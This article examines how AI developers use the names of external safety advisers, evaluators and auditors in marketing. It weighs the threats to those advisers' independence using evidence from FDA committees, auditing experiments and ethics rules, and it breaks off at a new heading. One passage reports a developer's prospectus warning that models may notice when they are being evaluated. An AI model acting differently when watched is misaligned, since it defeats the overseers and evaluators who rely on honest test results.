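# Independence of external AI safety advisers when developers use their endorsements in marketing

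## External advisers to AI developers and the ways their names are used

Companies that build the most capable AI systems ask outside experts and organisations to help judge whether those systems are safe. For example, a biologist might read a draft risk assessment, a psychiatrist might comment on how a chatbot should answer a user in distress, and a testing organisation might spend two weeks trying to make a model do something dangerous. The companies then name some of these people and organisations publicly, first in technical documents and later in material meant to win customers and investors.

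An external adviser is someone outside the developer's staff who advises it on safety, paid or unpaid, but has no power over its decisions. The adviser's name is valuable to the developer because a safety claim convinces more people when it seems to come from someone who does not profit from the product. Developers openly acknowledge that trust has commercial value. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective shareholders that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it", according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

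### Six roles that are easy to confuse

News reports tend to call all of these people "outside experts" or "independent reviewers", but their positions differ a good deal. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though individual contracts vary.

| Role | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it sees | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual adviser | The developer | The developer, or nobody | Whatever the developer chooses to show | Nothing |
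| Member of an advisory council | The developer | Usually the developer | Briefings and the questions the developer brings | Nothing; the council recommends |
| Contracted evaluator | The developer, by contract or invitation | The developer or charitable donors | Mostly the model's answers, sometimes internal documents | Its own findings |
| Auditor | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Non-public records, systems and staff | Whether a claim or standard holds |
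| Government tester | The government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | What the developer grants | Its own findings, unless a law adds more |
| Board safety committee | The company's board | The company | Anything directors can demand | Whatever the board delegates, which can include holding back a release |

Individual advisers are the most numerous and least visible kind. Before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults. Together they spoke 45 languages, and they had access to successive versions of the model for several months, according to the company's answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI described government institutes and testing laboratories separately. Anthropic's documentation also separates individuals from organisations, with one entry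 for consultations with unnamed subject experts and another for evaluations by named organisations.

Council members, such as those on OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, do similar work but hold an ongoing title from the developer. That title can keep appearing beside products the council never discussed.

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its risk assessments and reports what it finds. The best known are two small non-profits, METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluators that a developer only gives access to from those it commissions and pays. Payment can create a conflict of interest. Unpaid access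 removes that source of conflict, but the developer can still restrict what evaluators report, and it sets the terms in both cases.

An auditor is an evaluator that checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, with access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading developers were not yet being audited in this full sense. It did count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. A developer that called its model "audited" at the start of 2026 was therefore almost certainly claiming too much, though some states have since legislated on the matter.

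Government testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, take no money from the companies but still need their cooperation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cited a *Financial Times* report that the British institute got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson responded that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

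The board safety committee is not external, since its members are the company's own directors. Anthropic has another internal body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes the trust as intended to be an "independent body of financially disinterested trustees" with expertise in AI safety and other fields. The blogger Zvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he judges it a good governance body rather than a safety body. Brundage and colleagues argue that internal audit departments that companies call independent do not, on their own, meet the threshold for credible assurance.

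Under voluntary arrangements, only people inside the company can stop a release, even when the developer uses external advisers' names to reassure the public.

### Where the names appear

Developers use advisers' names differently in different documents. The least promotional use is in the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. An adviser's name usually appears there near a description of a test. In a July 2025 survey, OpenAI said it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant" and gave the card for its o3 model as an example (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

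By academic custom, a research paper can include a note limiting what its contributors' names imply, which advertisements rarely do. Brundage and colleagues, a group of more than forty that includes people from METR and Apollo Research, state on the first page of their paper that authorship does not mean a person agrees with every claim or that their employer endorses the paper.

A launch announcement reduces weeks of testing to a clause beside the price and the new features. A quotation in a company blog post goes further, because it uses the adviser's own words but the developer chooses which ones to print. In a sales deck, the name reaches a corporate buyer in a private meeting, so the adviser may never learn of it. Marketing Brew, a trade publication, found a job listing at Anthropic for someone to explain the "transformative potential of safe AI" to large organisations. The listing shows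 that safety is part of the sales pitch, but not that advisers' names are. Advertising to the general public leaves the least room for detail. Anthropic bought 90 seconds during the World Cup broadcast in July for a film that seemed designed to address the responsible use of AI.

A share prospectus is at the promotional end because it sells the company itself, but it fits awkwardly there because companies write it with litigation in mind. Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of Anthropic's prospectus, against 48 pages describing the business. Anthropic warned in it that models may notice when someone is evaluating them, which limits the company's ability to assess their safety. For that reason, investors cannot treat an evaluator's name as a guarantee.

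### From "tested" to "safe"

A factual mention states that a named person or body did a specified piece of work, without giving a verdict on the product. An invented example is "Larkfield spent ten days in March checking whether the model Orrery 2 could help a beginner break into a company's network." This sentence would be true whether the model failed to help or helped every time.

The shortened statement "Larkfield tested Orrery 2" adds nothing false, but it omits the scope, date and result of the test. In a system card, the surrounding pages supply these details. Readers of an advertisement have to fill them in themselves, and will assume the result was good because companies do not advertise failed tests. The mention then becomes an endorsement, a message that readers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser.

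The claim "We developed Orrery 2 with Larkfield" also changes Larkfield's position. The developer may have adjusted a filter after reading Larkfield's test report, which would make the claim defensible. Readers will still assume that Larkfield was a partner and approved of the outcome, so its next critical finding will look like criticism of its own work.

"Larkfield says Orrery 2 is safe" is a claim about the whole product in every use. Ten days of testing for one kind of misuse could not support that claim, and hardly any test could. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

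Like "tested", the word "reviewed" mentions an adviser's work but leaves out the result. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR examined part of a risk report by Anthropic, drawing on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could accurately write "METR reviewed our risk report" in a brochure whatever METR had concluded.

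A mention can also become outdated. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply to one defined version and use of a system, and that nobody should extend it to a developer, a model family or a brand. Brand advertising does extend it. If Larkfield tested Orrery 2 in March and the developer updates it in May, a banner reading "tested by Larkfield" refers to a version that is no longer on sale.

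### What independence consists of

The names of external advisers usually appear with the word "independent", which conveys very little on its own. It covers at least six separate qualities, and an adviser can have some of them without the others.

The obvious threat to an adviser's independence is money, including fees, shares in the company, and the fraction of an organisation's income that one client supplies. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on results and that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company under review. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a limit, because there are so few leading developers to work for. Donors' support is too small and unpredictable to solve this, according to Tech Policy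 Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, which proposes a common fund that the companies would pay into.

Whoever controls what an adviser sees can steer the adviser's conclusions without putting any pressure on the conclusions themselves. Choosing the adviser is another way to influence them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks, covers how it selects external reviewers and their timing and access. Written provisions are better than improvised ones, but the company under review still writes them.

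Editorial control is the power to decide what a published report or quotation says. An evaluator may reach its findings freely but still need the developer's consent to publish them. Contracts usually settle this privately, but in November 2025 OpenAI announced that it would share more about the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers.

Personal ties are hard to avoid because the field is small and many of the qualified people have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. Where that would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees handle narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead.

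Future prospects (the next contract, early access to the next model, a job) are the least visible of the six. Fixing an adviser's fee in advance does not address them. An unpaid adviser can still depend on the developer for everything else that makes the role worth having.

### Current practice

The fullest account of how far working evaluators have these things is the survey in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describes practice as of December 2025. Brundage and colleagues relied on published sources where these existed and otherwise on their own experience. Several of them work for the evaluators under discussion, and the lead author's organisation works in the same field. They know the conditions first-hand but would also gain from a larger market for auditing, so their specific observations deserve more weight than their estimate of how urgent the remedy is.

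Most evaluators reportedly get the same access as ordinary users. A few receive a model before launch, rarely more than a few weeks ahead, and some have only days to work. Evaluators seldom see how a developer trained the model or look inside it. Contracts are confidential and negotiated case by case. Tests cover a model at one point in time, and developers often change their systems afterwards without inviting evaluators back. The specialised workforce probably numbers a few hundred people. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

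They describe a structural risk to evaluators' independence, though they do not document a case in which an evaluator gave in to pressure. Participation is voluntary, and evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator that writes a critical report could lose access to the next model, so it may face pressure to soften its findings even if nobody threatens it. Ten months later, after OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to place evaluators inside their companies, Kalkar and colleagues still described independent evaluation as resting on the goodwill of a small group of firms.

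The survey also found that some developers cite outside testers without identifying them. Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether those assessors are free to discuss the work. One company in the Future of Life Institute survey replied that it had used outside organisations but would "prefer not to disclose their identities". This secrecy protects evaluators from being used in marketing, but it also gives the developer credit for outside scrutiny while leaving readers nobody to ask about it.

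Leaving out advisers' names is a poor solution because readers need to know who did the work to judge it. But once a name is published, the developer can use it for promotion and the adviser has something to lose. The question is under what conditions, and in which documents, a developer can name an external adviser or evaluator without biasing that person's judgement or misleading the people who rely on it.

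## Assessing whether lending a name would bias the adviser

An adviser who appears in a developer's marketing usually continues to assess that developer's products. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional testing firm, lets the developer quote its director at the launch of Orrery 2, then receives Orrery 3 for testing six months later. The earlier quotation could bias how Larkfield interprets the new results.

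Lending a name can bias an adviser without any dishonesty. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An adviser's confidence that they would never soften a finding is therefore weak evidence that they won't, and it is more useful to look at how the softening would happen.

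### How an endorsement can alter later judgement

Money is the most familiar source of bias, and future contracts matter more than past fees, which the developer cannot take back. Kalkar and colleagues point out that when developers can shop around, evaluators have an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business. An endorsement adds to that incentive because a quotation is useful to the developer only if it is favourable, whereas the developer pays a testing fee whatever the tests find.

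The developer can also withhold its next model from Larkfield, and an endorsement gives it more reason to do so. A critical report does more damage coming from a firm featured on Orrery's home page than from one that never praised Orrery, because it makes the developer's advertising look false. Larkfield will know this before it starts writing.

The wish to stay consistent with past praise can also bias an adviser. If the director called Orrery 2's safeguards "careful work", a failure in Orrery 3 embarrasses her too, and she may find herself looking for reasons to call it minor.

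Her reputation also now depends partly on the product. If Orrery 2 helps someone commit a serious crime, people will ask who vouched for it. That risk is a reason to be careful before she agrees to the quotation, but once she has agreed, it becomes a reason to hope that nothing is wrong and to doubt the first reports of a problem.

Finally, a developer does not need to influence its advisers if it picks people who already agree with it. US food companies, for example, can rely on panels of experts to conclude that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe". *Out of balance*, a study of these panels, identified 29 people who sat on six or more of them between 2015 and 2020. Two consulting firms appeared to use the same experts repeatedly. Those experts may all have been sincere. Selection works without changing anyone's mind, so an adviser cannot detect it by examining their own motives.

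### The five threats and the advocacy threat

Accountants have worked on this problem for longer, because the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants sorts threats to an accountant's objectivity into five types.

| Threat | Meaning in the code | What it could look like for an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgement | Larkfield hopes a warm quotation will bring another contract |
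| Self-review | The accountant fails to judge their own earlier work properly | Larkfield tests safeguards that it helped to design and then praised |
| Advocacy | The accountant promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers | The director recommends Orrery 2 to corporate buyers |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic | Larkfield's testers work beside the developer's staff for a year |
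| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | A manager hints that a harsh report would end early access |

Most of the routes above fit in this table. Fees and a shared reputation fall under self-interest, the loss of access falls under intimidation, and the wish for consistency falls between advocacy and self-review. The developer's choice of agreeable advisers doesn't clearly fit, because the code concerns the objectivity of an accountant who already has the job. An adviser could pass all five tests and still have been chosen for opinions the developer already knew about.

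Familiarity deserves more attention in AI than it usually gets. Besides the former jobs and shareholdings that tie evaluators to developers, Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing professional and social networks that evaluators and developers' staff share, and similar schools of thought about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Placing evaluators inside the companies, as is planned, would bring the two groups even closer.

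The advocacy threat describes marketing most directly of the five. The code's examples include promoting shares in a client, acting for a client in a dispute with a third party, and lobbying for legislation on a client's behalf. In each case the accountant takes the client's side before an outsider whose interests may differ. An adviser who recommends a model to buyers does the same, and an adviser whose praise appears in material for investors comes close to promoting shares.

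The audience and purpose of a statement matter as much as its tone. If Larkfield explains to a regulator what its ten-day test measured, it is answering a question, even if the answer helps the developer. Telling hospital purchasing managers that Orrery 2 is the responsible choice promotes the product. A factual mention in an advertisement, such as "Larkfield tested Orrery 2 for ten days in March", falls between the two. It contains no argument for the product, but giving permission to print it gives Larkfield a small stake in the campaign.

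Under the code, promotion becomes a threat when it goes far enough to compromise an accountant's objectivity. Accountants must judge whether it has gone that far by asking what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude. AI advisers could use the same test, since they are poorly placed to judge their own bias.

Advocacy creates a risk of bias that is harder to manage than the risk from a fee. An adviser who speaks at a launch faces the full risk even if unpaid, and the risk continues after a contract ends because the quotation stays online. A large firm can reduce the risk by separating the people who speak for a client from those who assess it, but a non-profit with twenty staff will struggle to do that.

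### Evidence from drug advisers

Most measurements of the size of these effects come from drug regulation, accounting and laboratory games, so they are analogues for AI advisers. None tests a marketing endorsement of an AI product. Kalkar and colleagues write about AI evaluators directly, but they argue from incentives and from failures in other industries and do not measure whether evaluators' findings shift.

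The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. It also collects reports of their financial interests, which lets researchers compare the two. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties with members who had none:

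- Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review, known as the sponsor, had 1.49 times the odds of voting its way.
- Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that chance could easily explain.
- Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds.

If a member without ties would favour the sponsor half the time, a member with 1.49 times the odds would do so about 60% of the time, and one with 4.97 times the odds about 83%. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, later said in a talk that an advisory role or an ownership stake raised the likelihood of favouring the sponsor from 50% to 85%, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

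Paid speaking is the closest thing in these data to lending a name. Committee members who were paid speakers for the sponsor alone also had higher odds of voting in its favor, according to a press release on *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (*The Milbank Quarterly*, 2014). Speaking accounted for 19% of the reported conflicts, behind consulting at 34% and ownership at 25%.

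These numbers do not show that the ties changed anyone's vote, because a company may invite doctors who already think well of its drugs and would have voted for them anyway. They also do not prove that several ties cancel each other out. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, a medical publisher, that members with several ties might depend less on any one firm, or might just be different people, perhaps more expert or more sceptical. She also worried that some doctors would collect extra ties to look like them.

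Other researchers disagree about how much ties matter. Two earlier studies found no significant relationship between ties and votes. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive link under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict and a significant negative link under a broader definition. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed. The figure of 4.97 is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a seat on an AI developer's council would affect its holder. It is safer for outsiders to infer little from the existence of a tie, but to treat an exclusive advisory role with suspicion.

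The results are more consistent for the public speakers who address these committees. Gentilini and colleagues report that speakers with financial conflicts had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The difference in probability is smaller than those ratios might make it seem, because most speakers favour approval anyway. Tripling the odds would raise an 80% chance of support to about 92%. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* reported that 82% of speakers supported approval, and that those who disclosed a conflict were 11 percent more likely to recommend it. Here too, companies have good reason to fund people who already like the drug, which could explain some of the gap.

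### Judging privately after taking a side publicly

Experiments can separate selection from influence, because the researcher decides who takes which side. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Nine later withdrew their answers. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor.

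That difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. But the client was imaginary, and the auditors had reasons to be on guard against bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

Another of their experiments comes closer to lending a name. It divided 112 people into groups of four, each made up of the buyer and seller of a company called E-Settle and an agent for each. The agents reported on the company's value to the buyer and seller, then gave the experimenter a private valuation. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned a bonus if their private figure came within $3 million of that. Despite the bonus, the agents' private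 valuations favoured their clients, averaging $17.6 million for sellers' agents and $9.8 million for buyers' agents.

The agents knew that their roles had affected them, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought they were about $0.9 million too high, but they were $2.9 million above the professors. Buyers' agents thought they were $0.13 million too low, but they were $4.2 million below the professors. Someone who corrects for their own bias using such an estimate will think they have been careful but still be wrong.

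The form of payment made no significant difference to the agents' private figures, whether they got a flat fee, a share of the outcome or a chance of future business. But with 56 agents spread over six groups, the study could have detected only a large effect. The hope of future business did change what agents told their clients. These agents accepted the client's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, against about half in the other groups, but two-thirds of the changes they suggested moved it further in the client's favour. So a developer cannot show that an adviser is independent by counting the changes the adviser asked for.

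A follow-up with 112 people and flat fees varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their clients erred by $1.4 million in the client's favour, and those who had met them erred by $3.5 million. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that less contact with clients reduces bias.

The effect should be smaller for AI evaluators, because their job is to find fault, whereas the agents' job was to serve their client. An endorsement adds a partisan element to a role that already has its own professional norms. On the other hand, the agents had been loyal for only an hour, to a company they would never hear of again, so the effect could be larger for evaluators with longer ties to a developer.

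The experiments also can't separate the effect of having a client from the effect of making a public statement, because every agent had a client and made a public statement. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may just have wanted their private figures to match their public ones, and they think working professionals would want this even more.

Psychologists have studied whether endorsing something changes the endorser's own opinion of it since 1959, when Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tasks designed to be dull. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students paid $1 later rated their enjoyment of the tasks at 1.35, against −0.05 for those paid $20. The usual interpretation is that $20 was enough to justify the lie, while students paid only $1 had to persuade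 themselves that they had meant it.

That interpretation is now in doubt. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a test across 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, many of whom wrote essays against their own opinion. According to the theory, people who felt free to refuse should have changed their minds more than people who felt they had little choice, but they did not. People who had written these essays did end up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about a neutral topic. Arguing for a position therefore seems to shift people towards it, at least briefly, even if Festinger's explanation is wrong.

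### Disclosure as a remedy

Disclosing a conflict of interest may do little to protect Larkfield's judgement, even if it helps readers. Disclosure is the standard response, so Larkfield might add "the developer paid for this work" under the quotation and think that is enough.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make biased advice worse. In the experiment, as described in Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, 146 students estimated the money in six jars. Advisers could handle the jars for as long as they liked before suggesting a figure, while estimators saw each jar for ten seconds. Advisers with a stake in high estimates exaggerated more when the estimators knew about that stake, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough. Cain's dissertation explains that advisers feel licensed to exaggerate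 once they have warned people, and may also want to make up for the discount they expect.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, reproduced this with a grid of dots. Ninety-seven advisers knew that 409 dots were filled and earned more if the person they advised guessed too high. On average, advisers overstated the number by 29 when their incentive stayed secret and by 92 when they had to disclose it. A direct replication with house prices also found the effect on advisers, but the effects on the people receiving the advice were weak.

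The result reversed when advisers could decline the conflict of interest. In the next experiment, 63% accepted the biased payment if it would stay secret, but only 33% did if they would have to disclose it, and average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8. Among 248 alumni of a US university, the shares were 39% and 16%. When disclosure was optional, 23% accepted. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, concluded from further studies that disclosure reminds advisers of the norm in their setting, so the direction of its effect depends on whether that norm puts clients or self-interest first.

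An adviser can nearly always avoid lending its name to marketing, which makes this one of the more hopeful findings. Larkfield gains most if it decides to publish the full terms before it accepts them, while it can still refuse, because a small-print disclosure under a quotation it has already agreed to comes too late.

### The case for lending a name

The opposing argument is that a named adviser risks their reputation if a product fails, while an anonymous tester does not. On this view, publicity makes expert judgement trustworthy, and unnamed advisers are the greater worry. Some accounting scholars similarly argue that the threat of lawsuits and outside scrutiny can outweigh an auditor's wish to please the client. Sah and Loewenstein's results support the general idea, since many people gave up money to avoid looking biased, and 74% of those who refused the conflict of interest in their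 second experiment gave an ethical reason.

Past cases weaken the argument that concern for reputation prevents bias. Credit rating agencies depend on their reputations, yet before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that failed to get the rating it wanted from one agency could go to another. Stock analysts put their names to their recommendations, but Cain notes that 11 of the 16 who followed Enron still rated it a buy less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. Moore and colleagues suggest one reason is that the pressures towards bias are immediate, while the penalties for error are distant and uncertain.

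Reputation seems to discipline an adviser best when a mistake comes to light soon and people can trace it to whoever made it. Another laboratory can check a claim like "The model completed none of our 30 intrusion tasks" next week. "Orrery 2 is safe" may take years to prove wrong, and by then the release of several newer versions will have made the mistake hard to trace. An adviser who relies on this discipline should therefore endorse only narrow claims.

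The argument that lending its name gives an adviser bargaining power is stronger than it first appears. A developer that has advertised Larkfield's involvement would face awkward questions if it dropped the firm, and Larkfield can threaten to withdraw its name. Public disagreement by named experts can also have consequences. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against its advisory committee's objections. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, then declined to cover the drug outside clinical trials, Congress investigated, and the maker eventually withdrew it.

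But that committee advised a regulator, and its disagreement was on the public record. A developer's council usually meets in private at the developer's invitation. Even experts with less at stake often keep quiet in public. Sean Tunis, a former FDA and Medicare official on the panel that AJMC covered, recalled that experts would privately doubt the evidence for some drugs, but almost none would say so at a microphone. An adviser has leverage only if they are free to leave, willing to say why, and less dependent on the developer than the developer is on them.

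Unpaid advisers may also be more captured than paid ones. Money is a visible motive, so a paid adviser knows what to guard against. An unpaid adviser gets early access, status and interesting company, and may still believe they are independent. In the E-Settle experiment, agents paid a flat fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by it. Drug regulation has a related gap. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has policed conflicts of interest more closely among its scientific advisers than among patient and consumer representatives, whose organisations may take money from drug companies.

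Payment can still bias an adviser. In Pham-Kanter's data, ownership stakes were among the ties associated with pro-sponsor votes, and researchers working with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat found that changing how auditors were chosen and paid changed what they reported. Refusing a fee removes one source of bias but not the others.

Refusing all involvement also has a downside. Cooper and Riskind found that after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest from drug committees, average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval went up. If every careful evaluator refuses to let a developer mention its work, the developer will use the names of less careful people instead.

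### Questions to answer before agreeing

An adviser can turn all this into a few questions, and should write down the answers before seeing the developer's draft. Showing the answers to someone with no stake in the relationship helps, since people in these experiments judged their own bias badly.

- Will the adviser have to judge this developer's products again? If the work is finished, most of the routes to bias close.
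- How much of the adviser's income, model access and professional standing comes from this one developer? Work for its competitors may reduce the dependence, but extra ties that exist only for show do not.
- Does the proposed text describe the work, or does it recommend the product? The adviser should be willing to repeat the same sentence to a regulator or to someone the product has harmed.
- What finding in the next test would make the adviser withdraw the statement? If no plausible finding would, the adviser has already taken a side.
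- Why did the developer choose this adviser, whom else did it ask, and did it drop anyone who disagreed?
- Can somebody who had no part in the endorsement carry out the next assessment?
- Would the adviser still accept if every term of the arrangement, including unpaid benefits, appeared next to the quotation?
- What would happen if the adviser said no to the marketing and yes to the testing? If the honest answer is that the testing would stop, the developer already has a hold on the adviser's judgement, and the endorsement would tighten it.

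## Checking which conflict-of-interest rules apply

An adviser satisfied with those answers may still be unable to agree, because an employer, a funder or a government may restrict what they can accept. The rules differ greatly between officials, academics and evaluators, but nearly all bind the adviser, not the developer, and they mainly cover money. A company that uses an adviser's name without permission may therefore break no conflict-of-interest rule, and an adviser who takes no fee may face few formal limits on praising a product.

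### Serving and former officials

US executive branch employees face the clearest ban on endorsements. Under 5 CFR 2635.702, part of the government's standards of ethical conduct, they may not use their position or title to endorse a product, service or enterprise, or let anyone else use it to do so. An official who privately compliments a developer could break the rule by letting it print the compliment with her job title in an advertisement.

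In the regulation's example, a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission may not appear in a television commercial and say that the commission has found her former employer's appliance safe. Similarly, the director of a government testing centre would not be allowed to tell a launch audience that her staff had found Orrery 2 safe, even if the claim were true and nobody had paid her.

Officials may endorse something only if a statute gives them the job of promoting it, or if they are recording that a product meets an agency's standard or has won recognition under an agency's programme. If the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation certified models against its own standard, its staff could say which ones had passed. They could not use this second exception to call a model safe after an informal test.

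The standards also cover outside experts who work part-time for an agency as "special government employees". A professor in this position can let a developer use her name, subject to other rules, but not her government title. When she speaks or writes in a personal capacity, she can list the government post among her biographical details if it gets no more prominence than the others.

Each agency disciplines its own staff, so the ban works only if the agency is willing to apply it. In 2017 Kellyanne Conway, a counsellor to President Trump, urged television viewers to buy Ivanka Trump's products. The Office of Government Ethics recommended disciplinary action, but the White House replied that she had meant no harm and that its lawyers had spoken to her. The ban also stops applying when an official leaves. A former head of a testing centre could appear in an advertisement the next day, although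 other laws may stop her from lobbying her old colleagues.

For two years after leaving office, British ministers must seek advice before taking outside jobs. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave that advice until it closed in October 2025. A month earlier, it considered an application from Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic.

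In ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the letter setting out its advice, the committee found no sign that the job was a reward for anything Sunak had done in office. It worried more that people would think Anthropic was buying access to the government, at a time of heavy lobbying over how to regulate AI. It set these conditions:

- Sunak must never use privileged information from his time as a minister.
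- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, use his contacts there to help the company, or start any contact with the government on its behalf.
- For the same period, he must not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts related to the UK government's work.
- For the same period, he may advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and must avoid matters that conflict with his time as prime minister.

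None of the conditions concerns the use of Sunak's name. Suppose Anthropic had put "Our advisers include the former prime minister Rishi Sunak" on a slide for a British hospital trust. Sunak would probably have complied with the conditions, since he would not have lobbied or contacted anyone, but the slide would have suggested the kind of access that worried the committee. The committee would have had grounds to object because Anthropic had confirmed in writing that his role would focus on internal advice, but that confirmation described his job and did not cover publicity. The committee did say that its advice was "not an endorsement of the appointment", which protects the committee's own name.

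Sunak said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he set up with his wife. That removes most of the personal gain, but it would not change how a buyer reads the slide. The two-year conditions expired in July 2026, a few months before Anthropic filed to go public, and only the ban on using privileged information remains.

The Ministerial Code says ministers must follow the committee's advice, but the committee could not fine anyone. It relied mainly on publicity, publishing its letters once an appointment became public. The government's independent adviser on ministerial standards has since taken over cases involving former ministers. As a member of Parliament, Sunak was also banned from paid lobbying, a rule the parliamentary authorities enforce.

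### Academics

A professor who advises a developer may have to follow rules on time, money and the use of the university's name. The time limits are rarely an obstacle, because many US universities let professors spend about one day a week on outside work, and an advisory council that meets every few weeks fits easily within that.

Universities scrutinize money more closely. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires faculty and staff to avoid or mitigate financial conflicts, including perceived ones. MIT counts pay, sponsored travel and shares together, so a professor cannot reduce an interest by taking part of it as shares. Researchers who are unsure should ask their head of department or the university's conflict of interest officer. MIT has separate guidance for cases where a research sponsor's rules differ from its own.

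The most detailed sponsor rules in the US come from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers it funds must tell their university if a year's payments from one company and their shares in it total more than $5,000, or if they own any shares in a company that is not publicly traded. The university then decides whether the interest could significantly affect the funded research.

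Suppose a psychiatrist has an NIH grant to study teenage depression and earns $8,000 a year from a seat on a developer's well-being council. She must tell her university about the fee. If the university decides that the fee could affect how she designs, conducts or reports her study, it must manage the conflict, report it to the NIH and give the public some details on request. If she serves without pay, she usually has nothing to declare except sponsored travel, however often the developer quotes her. The rule exists to protect her study, and it does not require anyone to disclose her fee to readers of the developer's announcement.

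Universities have separate rules about their names, which usually let staff identify themselves by job and employer but forbid anyone to suggest that the university endorses a product. A developer could normally print "Professor of psychiatry" and the university's name under a quotation, but not put the university's crest beside a picture of the product. Because universities own their names and crests as trademarks, they can also act against the developer, which few of the other bodies in this section can do. A professor who has agreed to a quotation should show the finished page to the university's communications office, since the layout can make a permitted job title look like the university's endorsement.

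A retired regulator, freelance researcher or campaigner on an advisory council may have no employer to ask for permission and no funder to report to. Only their contract and the general law, including the rules on disclosure in advertisements, protect them. A developer that wants to name its advisers freely therefore has a reason to prefer people without employers, even though a university's refusal might save both sides from a mistake.

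### What evaluators have promised

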